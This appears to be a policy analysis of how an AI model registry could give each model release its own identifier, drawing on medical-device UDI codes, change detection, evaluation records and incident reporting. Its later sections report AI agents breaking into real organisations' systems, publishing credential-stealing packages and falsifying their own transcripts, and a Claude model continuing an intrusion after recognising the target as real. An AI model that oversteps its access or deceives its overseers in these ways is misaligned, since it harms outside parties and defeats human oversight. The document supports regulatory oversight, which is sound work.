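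The code should be most useful in a recall, because a hospital could search its records for the faulty lot or release, but only if staff had recorded the code. The prosthesis study found that medical records did not even contain the brand name. None of the figures above show whether UDI has made recalls faster.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* recommends that researchers state the version of the AI system and, where available, an identifier such as a UDI that changes when the system is updated. Its companion for trial plans, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, recommends the same. Readers can then tell whether two trials tested the same version.

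### What carries over to AI models

McKernon and colleagues list the UDI database, which is meant to track devices precisely throughout their life, among the precedents for an AI registry. Their own design is looser, since developers could group models into families and maintain information only on the most capable ones in each measurable dimension. A registry modelled on UDI would keep a permanent number for every version, including the weaker ones.

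| Part of the UDI system | Nearest equivalent for an AI model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic UDI-DI | Model family | Good |
| Device identifier | A version with its own test results | Partial, since a general-purpose model has no single use to test |
| Production identifier | A release, with the hash of its weights and a number for its configuration | Good |
| Labeler | The developer, or a company that sells the model under its own name | Good |
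| Accredited issuing agency | A private body that assigns numbers | Good |
| Public database | The public part of the registry entry | Good, with extra fields |
| Label or "About" screen | A code in every API response | Good for direct customers, poor for everyone else |

The two-part code is the most useful feature, because an update gets a new code even if the developer misjudges the update's size. OpenAI might have considered its sycophantic update to GPT-4o too small for a new device identifier. The update would still have needed a new production identifier, and so would the version that replaced it. A user who had recorded the code with an answer could later have told which release the answer came from.

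The EU requires medical software without a user interface to be able to send its UDI through an API. An AI service could likewise send an identifier with every answer. A customer of Claude Sonnet 5, whose log in August 2026 showed only an undated model name, would then have an identifier for the exact release. This would still be only the operator's claim, so the registry entry would have to link the identifier to the hash of the weights, and an inspector would have to check what the server was running.

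Accredited issuers could also assign identifiers to AI models. McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the registry itself with minimal outsourcing. In the US device system, private bodies assign the numbers while the regulator keeps control of the database. International bodies could issue numbers that several countries accept, which would help match one country's registrations to another's.

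A code for each release would let a regulator recall a faulty update without suspending the whole model. But the registry should not copy the FDA's power to remove a banned device's entry, because a court may need that entry years later. The EU keeps data on devices that have left the market. It also states that a device's listing in its database does not show that the device complies with the law. An AI registry that sets no standard for entry would need the same warning.

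If the EU applied its medical rule on components to AI, its AI database could also show which model a system runs on. Under that rule, a component that counts as a medical device and is available separately needs its own UDI, unless it is part of a configurable device that has one. A model that businesses can buy separately would likewise have its own code, and the database entry for a recruitment tool built on it would have to include that code.

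### Where the analogy fails

Wristline performs one task, so the company can measure its performance with two percentages. A frontier model may both write code and answer medical questions, and an update can improve one ability and damage the other. The EU's first trigger, a change in the "original performance", has no clear meaning for such a model until someone chooses which tests count. Intended use is even less helpful, since a developer could always describe the model's purpose as general assistance.

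The division into major and minor changes also depends on a company being able to predict an update's effects. This is reasonable for a security patch to conventional software, but much less so for changes to a model's weights, such as rounding. Because rounding saves memory, a company could call it an improvement in operating efficiency, which needs only a new UDI-PI. But rounding can weaken refusals, as Kadadekar found, and under the EU rule a change that affects safety needs a new UDI-DI. The company would have to run safety tests on the rounded copy to know which identifier it needed.

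The medical databases lack information an AI registry would need. *Charting a new course in healthcare* objects that EUDAMED and the FDA's database have no fields for early-stage algorithms or training data and proposes a separate registry for medical AI that would describe the whole model. The US rules also exempt investigational devices and devices used solely for research. An AI registry with the same exemptions would omit many models that developers use only internally.

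The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling* (1976) already lets downloaded medical software, which has no package, display its code at start-up or through a menu. But a screen like Wristline's works because the program and its user are in the same place. A person who uses a travel app built on someone else's model never sees the API response, and the app may send her next question to a different model. To give her a usable code, the app's operator would have to store the code that came with each answer and show it on request.

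## How a registry handles frequent model updates

With a two-part code like the one for medical devices, a registry could give every release of a model its own number. It would still have to decide how much information developers must file with each release. Officials could not read a full file for every small update, but if developers filed only at major launches, entries would soon describe models no longer in use.

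### The pace of releases

Anthropic released new models on eight dates between June and early November 2026, about one every three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Models |
|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 |
| July | Opus 5 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 |
| October | Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

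Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) give those two models' launch dates. CNA reported the later launches in *Anthropic rolls out second Claude 5.5 model as it builds toward IPO* and *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*.

The version numbers do not show whether a release came from a new pre-training run or from further training of an older model. Some products also depend on earlier releases. For example, Opus 5.5 passes many cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). A change to the older model would therefore also change the newer product.

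### Changes behind a fixed name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The study is evidence of how much an update can change a model's behavior, but not of concealment, because the versions were openly different.

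The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was closer to a silent change. OpenAI did not proactively announce it because the company expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It has since promised to announce subtle updates too.

A later case involves the API name gpt-5-chat-latest. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had another model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns, and research assistants graded the replies. Between August and October 2025, the model's behaviour changed from mostly harmful to mostly helpful. Customers could tell from the word "latest" that the model might change, but not when it had changed.

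Outsiders can now detect changes to a model cheaply. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded these log probabilities for the first token of the reply. The values vary slightly between requests, but a jump in their average indicates a change. In laboratory tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

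The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two hosts declined to give details and two companies did not reply. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 may not have involved a different model. The researchers also counted only large jumps, so they may have missed smaller updates.

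*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that does not need token probabilities. The tester finds prompts for which two first tokens are exactly tied as the most likely, so an unchanged model picks each about half the time. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. Suppose the tester asks five such prompts three times each. An unchanged model has about a 1/4 chance of giving the same token all three times on one prompt, so it would do so on all five in only about one test in 1,000, since (1/4)^5 = 1/1,024.

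Over 23 days this method flagged lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, on 29 January, when the host redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) also found that stability differed substantially between hosts of the same model.

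Some changes leave the weights alone. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to three causes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies.

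The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. A registry that tracked only the weights would have recorded none of the three changes.

### The family rule

McKernon and colleagues wanted to spare developers a full entry for every variant. GPT-3 was originally a family of eight models, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. The proposal borrows from American drug registration, where one entry can cover the same medicine in several strengths. It works as follows:

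1. A developer may add a new version to an existing family. The family's entry gives full information about its most capable version on each measure.
2. A version needs a full submission if it exceeds the family's best by a set margin, for example 20%, in number of parameters, total training compute, amount of training data, or the result of a test for a dangerous capability such as cyberattack or autonomous replication. Crossing a fixed score, such as 80% on a replication test, also counts.
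3. For any other version, the developer reports only the name.
4. Twice a year the developer confirms that its entries are still accurate or corrects them, even if it has released nothing.

The proposal also sets a time limit, which it gives in two forms. A version released more than three years after the first registration needs a full submission, but one deployed after more than two years needs a new family. Since the two-year limit comes first, the three-year one seems to have no effect.

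A developer has an incentive to put all its models in one family, because it could then register most of them by name alone. McKernon and colleagues therefore propose that the members of a family share their duties. All must have the same security measures and openness, so an open-weight model could not join a family of closed ones. If one version becomes capable enough to require stronger cybersecurity, every other version must have it too. A developer with a small chatbot and a model skilled at cyberattacks would probably register them in separate families.

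This safeguard is weak at first because the registry itself imposes no safety standards. The shared duties would become burdensome only when later laws set requirements that depend on capability. A company that guards all its closed models equally well could put them in one family without extra burden.

### Whether the 20% measures detect post-training gains

Post-training normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, adds little data and uses far less compute than the original training. McKernon and colleagues note that it can still have a disproportionate effect. A long reinforcement-learning run could pass the 20% threshold for compute, but for most updates only the capability test could trigger a full submission.

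The result of that test depends on which models are in the family. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, Mynavi News reports scores of 66.4% for Opus 5.5, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 52.3% for Opus 5. The benchmark does not measure dangerous capability, but its scores illustrate the calculation. Opus 5.5 scored 27% higher than Opus 5 and 19% higher than Fable 5.1, so it would need a full submission if the family contained just Opus models, but only a name report if the family also included Fable 5.1. If the 20% meant percentage points, neither gap would be large enough to require a full submission. If it means a relative increase, no later version can reach it once a family's best score exceeds 83.3%, because the maximum is 100%.

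The proposal also leaves unclear whether the family's best includes versions that the developer reported only by name. Suppose a model scores 40% on a cyberattack test and gains one percentage point a week for 25 weeks. If officials compare each version with the one before, every update falls far short of a 20% relative gain, and the score reaches 65% without a full submission. If they compare it with the last full submission, the developer must file in week 9, at 49%, and again in week 19, at 59%. Comparing with the last full submission is clearly better, and the rule should require it.

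A capability test can also miss a change in what the model is inclined to do. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew.

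Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, so they may not resemble a developer's ordinary updates. But operators do change reasoning settings, as Anthropic did in its coding tool. A registry that relies on behavioural tests should ask for results with reasoning on and off, if the model allows both.

### One half-year under different triggers

Suppose a fictional developer, Aldermoor AI, registers its model Heron 2.1 and then releases a post-training update every week for 25 weeks. Each update uses 0.5% of the original training compute and has little effect on any capability score. In week 26, Aldermoor releases Heron 3, a newly pre-trained model that used 50% more training compute than the original Heron 2.1.

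By week 25, the total compute behind Heron 2.1 has grown to 112.5% of the original figure. Heron 3's total is a third higher than that, so it needs a full submission. The table shows what Aldermoor would file under each trigger.

| Trigger | Filings in the half-year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Family rule | 1 full submission, 25 name reports, 1 confirmation | A name does not identify the weights |
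| Every new hash | 26 entries | Misses new prompts, filters and settings |
| 20% more compute | 1 full submission | Misses most gains from post-training |
| 20% gain on a capability test | 26 sets of test results, and a full submission for each large gain | Misses behaviour that nobody tests |
| Two-level identifier | 1 new version number, 26 release codes | Needs another rule for changing the version number |
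| Pre-approved range of change | 26 sets of test results and 1 full submission, if every update stays within the range | Chance can push a score outside the range |

The family rule works less well if the updates are larger. At 1.2% each, Heron 2.1's total would reach 130% of the original compute, and Heron 3 would exceed that total by only 15%. Another measure would probably still trigger a full submission. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is pre-training compute, N is active parameters and D is training tokens, a 50% increase in C requires N or D to rise by at least about 22%, because 1.22 × 1.22 ≈ 1.5.

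The hash rule requires no judgement about which changes are significant, but it would produce 52 entries instead of 26 if the 8-bit copy of each version that Aldermoor serves needed its own entry. Under existing law, the EU would treat the 25 updates as part of one model because they share a pre-training run. California lets large developers define "substantially modified", and China requires amended filings without specifying which changes count. The EU's medical device rules come closer to a usable list of significant changes, but they are written for products with one purpose.

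For a pre-approved range, Aldermoor and the registry would agree on limits in advance, such as Heron helping with at most 6% of a fixed set of harmful requests. Aldermoor would submit only the test results and hash for an update within the limits, but would need to make a full submission for one outside them. An American device company sets similar limits for its own "version or model", but here the registry would have to approve them. A model outside the range could still go on sale, so the range need not become a pass mark.

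The limits must allow for chance. If Heron's true rate stays at 5% and each test uses 1,000 different requests, one or two of the 25 updates would probably score above 6% anyway. Kaplan found that most of the noise in such measurements came from the tested model rather than the AI judge, so Aldermoor would gain more from using more requests than from using a better judge.

A two-level identifier seems the best basis for handling frequent updates, because even an update that Aldermoor misjudged would get its own release code, tied to a hash of the weights and a commitment to the configuration. The compute and capability measures could then determine when a new version number and a full submission are due.

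### Automated submission and staff review

A developer's release software could file most updates with the registry automatically. Spoczynski and Melara want automated signing and verification built into the pipelines that developers use to test and release models. They estimate that a typical production deployment may have to verify dozens of variants a day. If the weights are hashed in a Merkle tree, the developer has to rehash only a small part of the model after an update to a few layers, but nearly all of it after post-training that changes most of the weights.

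Aldermoor's software would send the registry the new hash, the parent version's hash, the configuration commitment, the test results and a signature. The registry's software would check that the signature is valid, the parent version is on file and nothing is missing. It would then compare the test results with the limits and return a signed receipt. The new version would start answering customers only after that.

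Staff could not review every update in the same depth. If ten developers each updated five models weekly, the registry would receive 2,600 filings a year. At two working days each, reviewing them would take about 24 full-time officials. If officials read only two required full submissions per model each year, one person could do it.

Automatic receipts also allow quick repairs. If OpenAI had needed an official's approval to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the faulty version would have stayed in use longer. The registry would already have had the old version's hash, so OpenAI would have needed to file only new dates. Both versions were presumably in use during the day the rollback took, so the registry must allow their periods of use to overlap.

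An automated registry can only check that test results are present and within limits, so it would have accepted the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good before the release, and a trial with a small number of users went well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. An official would probably have accepted the update too, unless the file included the testers' doubts, so the registry should ask for them.

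Officials could also examine some routine updates at random. If each update had a one-in-ten chance of selection and Aldermoor had misreported five of its 25 updates, the chance of picking at least one of the five would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. That may deter a company that expects to file for years, but random checks at this rate would miss many isolated cases.

The registry could use the detection methods itself to find changes that a company never files, and officials could ask the developer about any change that has no matching entry. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks on one endpoint at $0.14 a year, at GPT-4.1 prices. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned the probabilities their method needs, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports usable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. The requests would have to look like ordinary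 traffic so that a dishonest provider could not single them out. New hardware would also set off some alerts, so the registry would need a replay of logged requests before accusing anyone of changing the model.

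## Tying evaluation results and incident reports to a version

After each update, the registry's test results may describe a version that is no longer in service. Similarly, the developer may have replaced the model involved in an incident by the time a regulator reads the report. Each test result or incident report describes one checkpoint in one configuration, so a registry can use it for a later decision only if the record identifies both the checkpoint and the configuration.

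### Two results for Claude Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The model could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower".

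Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A registry with a single entry for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have been out of date within weeks.

Ten attempts leave a lot of room for chance. A score of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with one from about 26% to 88% (these are 95% confidence intervals). Suppose the two checkpoints were in fact equally good at The Last Ones. Together they succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts. If someone dealt those nine successes out at random, the probability that the April checkpoint would get three or fewer is

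(25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10) / 167,960 ≈ 0.18.

The numerator counts the ways to give the April checkpoint three, two, one or no successes, and the denominator counts all the ways to place nine successes among 20 attempts. A gap at least this large in the newer checkpoint's favour would appear by luck almost one time in five. The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, but if AISI also made ten attempts at it in April, luck alone would give all three successes to the newer checkpoint about one time in ten. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% at the usual 5% significance level, and it allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt.

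The registry should record a result as "3 of 10" rather than "30%", along with the test settings. In a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit, and all six on every attempt without it. An entry reporting that GPT-5.5 sometimes failed the sixth task would be misleading unless it also gave the limit.

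### A leaderboard score for a different model

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model and advertised its high position on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that position with an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that people could not download. Meta's announcement labeled the version as experimental, but a reader could easily assume that the score belonged to the released weights, which ranked much lower when they later appeared on the leaderboard.

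If LMArena had shown a hash of the tested model's weights beside the score, anyone who had downloaded the released version could have found in minutes that the two didn't match. But if the leaderboard's operators received only the model's answers and not its weights, Meta would have had to supply the hash. The operators could have compared the two versions' answers, but only after the release.

### What a test result needs

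A result is transferable if someone who did not run the test can decide whether it applies to a given model. The table lists the fields needed to decide this and compares them with AISI's May results for The Last Ones.

| Field | What AISI published | What the field is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the weights | "A newer checkpoint", with no hash | Matching the result to a registry entry |
| Safeguards on or off | Not stated | Separating what the weights can do from what customers can get |
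| Tools and budget | Network access, up to 100 million tokens | Judging whether more resources would change the result |
| Test | The Last Ones, 32 steps, no active defenders | Repeating the test |
| Outcome | 6 of 10 attempts | Calculating the margin of error |
| Date of the test | Not stated | Placing the result before or after an update |
| Tester's signature | None, apart from publication on AISI's website | Showing who vouches for the result |

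AISI wrote its posts to inform the public about a trend, so they did not need the missing fields. AISI could send the hash and the safeguard settings to a registry confidentially.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the report that a developer sends to the AI Office must already explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and how the scores compare across versions and test settings. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An inspector could replay these samples on the registered weights, which could help connect a score to a checkpoint. Five short answers would be too few to detect a subtle change in the model, but a long transcript of a simulated attack might be enough.

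### When a result lapses

A test result remains true of the checkpoint the tester examined, but after an update it may no longer be good evidence about the version in service. That depends on what the developer changed and whether the result was reassuring.

| Change | Test found a dangerous ability | Test found no dangerous ability | Test of refusals or filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter or system prompt, same weights | Stands | Stands if the safeguards were off | Lapses |
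| New tools or a larger token budget | Stands | Lapses | Lapses |
| New weights | Stands until a new test of equal effort fails to find it | Lapses | Lapses |
| No change for six months | Stands | Due for a new test | Due for a new test |

Alarming evaluation results should remain valid longer than reassuring ones, because otherwise a developer could get rid of a bad result by releasing a trivial update. Under this rule, AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones would rightly have carried over to the newer checkpoint, and its finding that the model failed at Cooling Tower would rightly have lapsed.

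For small updates, a developer could rerun a short automated set of tests and mark the older results as inherited from the tested version. It would run the full tests only for updates that need a full submission.

The Code's rule for revising a model report is similar but looser. A revision can be required after, for example, further post-training, additional tools, more computing power per answer, or serious incidents or near misses. If the trigger is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The rule is weak because the developer decides what counts as material, and because it applies to the report as a whole rather than to each result in it.

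### What an incident report must say about the model

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed similar laws.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | What the report must say about the model |
|---|---|---|
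| California (SB 53) | 15 days | Whether the incident involved internal use, and a short description of the incident |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 72 hours | The same |
| EU (Code of Practice) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The model involved, and a description of the material that shows its involvement |

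The Code has the most extensive requirements. Its glossary defines "model" as the relevant version or versions where the context requires it, so a report on GPT-4o should presumably specify which version of GPT-4o, though the Code does not prescribe an identifier. The final report, due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident, must also analyse the cause and describe the inputs and outputs that led to it. Until then, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks.

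This staged approach suits version tracing because a developer may need days to search its logs, and it can state in the first report that it does not yet know the version. But *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal on the Commission's reporting template, finds no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. If a later report corrected the version, an official might not realize which report was current.

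The European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has better fields. They cover the system's registration number in the EU database, its model, its serial and lot numbers, and its software version. An official could use the registration number to find the database entry. However, the template has no separate field for a general-purpose model inside the system, so a report on a faulty recruitment tool could identify the tool exactly without naming the model it runs on.

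An incident record in a registry would need these fields:

- the identifier of each model involved, marked as confirmed or suspected
- the part each model played
- the safeguards, tools and network access it had at the time
- the start and end dates
- a commitment to the logs or transcripts

An incident report should stay attached to the version involved and to later versions made from it until the developer files evidence of a fix. If the configuration caused the incident, the warning belongs on the system's record, not the record for the weights.

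### The Hugging Face breach and the EU's definition

OpenAI reported the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face to the AI Office, but it may not have been required to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains why.

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", but it defines the term for AI systems. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here appears to mean physical objects. The agents damaged no physical objects, so on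 a literal reading the Act did not require a report.

The Commission's guidelines and the Code extend the legislature's definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. LawAI considers this reading correct because the duty exists to tell regulators about systemic risks, and a definition that left out cyberattacks would defeat that purpose. The opposing argument is that the definition the legislature wrote does not include them.

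A second difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident under the Act, because even an indirect contribution is enough, and that the report must then cover the internal model too. An incident that involved only internal models might not have to be reported.

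There is already some evidence of underreporting. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

California's definition of a reportable incident has similar gaps. In its recommendations for amending SB 53, LawAI notes that three of the four kinds require physical harm or, for one, very large financial damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, so this category might apply, but only if the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether the internal model exceeds SB 53's compute threshold, because OpenAI has not published the model's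 training compute. A confidential registry entry for internal models would have settled that question.

A registry entry for GPT-5.6 Sol would also have needed to state that OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards for the evaluation, because a bare link to the breach could mislead customers about the product they were using. The incident report itself could create an entry for the internal model, with a hash of the weights and a registration number that later reports could cite. This would work only if OpenAI still had the weights. LawAI has proposed that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years, and that evidence should include the weights.

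### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other and left a connection open.

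| Model | What it did | What a registry of released models could link |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and continued after its reasoning identified the target as real | The product's entry |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour | The product's entry, and Fable 5's if the two share weights |
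| An internal research test model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real | Nothing |

Even for the two named models, a registry could tie an incident only loosely to a version, because Anthropic's post does not give the checkpoints, which may have been earlier than the released ones. All three models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public products. A customer who found the Mythos 5 incident in the registry would need that information to judge whether the incident was relevant.

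A registry could not have helped the victims identify the model responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. A company that installed the malicious package would have seen an account name on a public website, with no sign that an AI model was involved. Only Anthropic's transcripts linked the incidents to a model. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, so a hash stored with each transcript would have been enough to identify the exact checkpoints, including the unreleased one.

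Responsibility for the incidents is also divided. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, and the open connection belongs on a record of the test environment. But Opus 4.7 persisted after it had identified a real target, which is evidence about its weights. The registry would have to link the incident to both the test environment and the weights.

These numbers are not enough to rank the models. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic does not report how many runs each model had, so Opus 4.7's four runs may only reflect more testing. Anthropic also warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Incident records should therefore include the number of comparable runs or sessions whenever the developer knows it.

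### Records after release and shared databases

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in tests before release. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that developers regularly publish "model deployment cards" with statistics on real use, for example every financial quarter. The cards could cover misuse, successful and failed jailbreaks, and honesty towards users. When models are used inside the company, the cards could also count agents' attempts to escape their environment or collude. Most of the data already exists, and the developer could share some of it only with regulators or auditors.

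Quarterly totals would mix versions together. Anthropic released new models on four dates between July and September 2026, the last on 28 September. A single jailbreak rate for that quarter would average several models and include almost no data on Sonnet 5.5, which customers had used for three days by the end of the quarter. The cards should give the figures for each version and the number of sessions they are based on.

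Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu also propose that an independent registry keep a profile of each AI agent, listing the underlying model, its evaluations and the agent's provider. If the profile gave the model's registration number instead of its name, a report from someone the agent had harmed could be matched to the right test results.

Public incident databases are less precise. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in the incident monitor that the OECD compiles from news coverage. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", attributes the three breaches to "Claude AI models", although Anthropic had named two of the models. One entry is weak evidence about the whole database, but a monitor based on news reports will often lack the model version.

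Government databases could be more exact, but their contents are not widely shared. California may share incident reports with federal and state agencies, but not with other developers exposed to the same fault, and the public receives only aggregated information once a year. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that the state still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. LawAI wants officials to be able to send confidential alerts to other developers. For open-weight models, a registry could make these alerts much more useful, because officials could search for the hash of the weights and warn every company that had registered them.

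The volume of reports may soon make exact identifiers necessary in practice. LawAI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models behaved in ways that evaluators would consider problematic. That is too many to sort by reading descriptions, but software could group them by version if each report gave the identifier in its own field.
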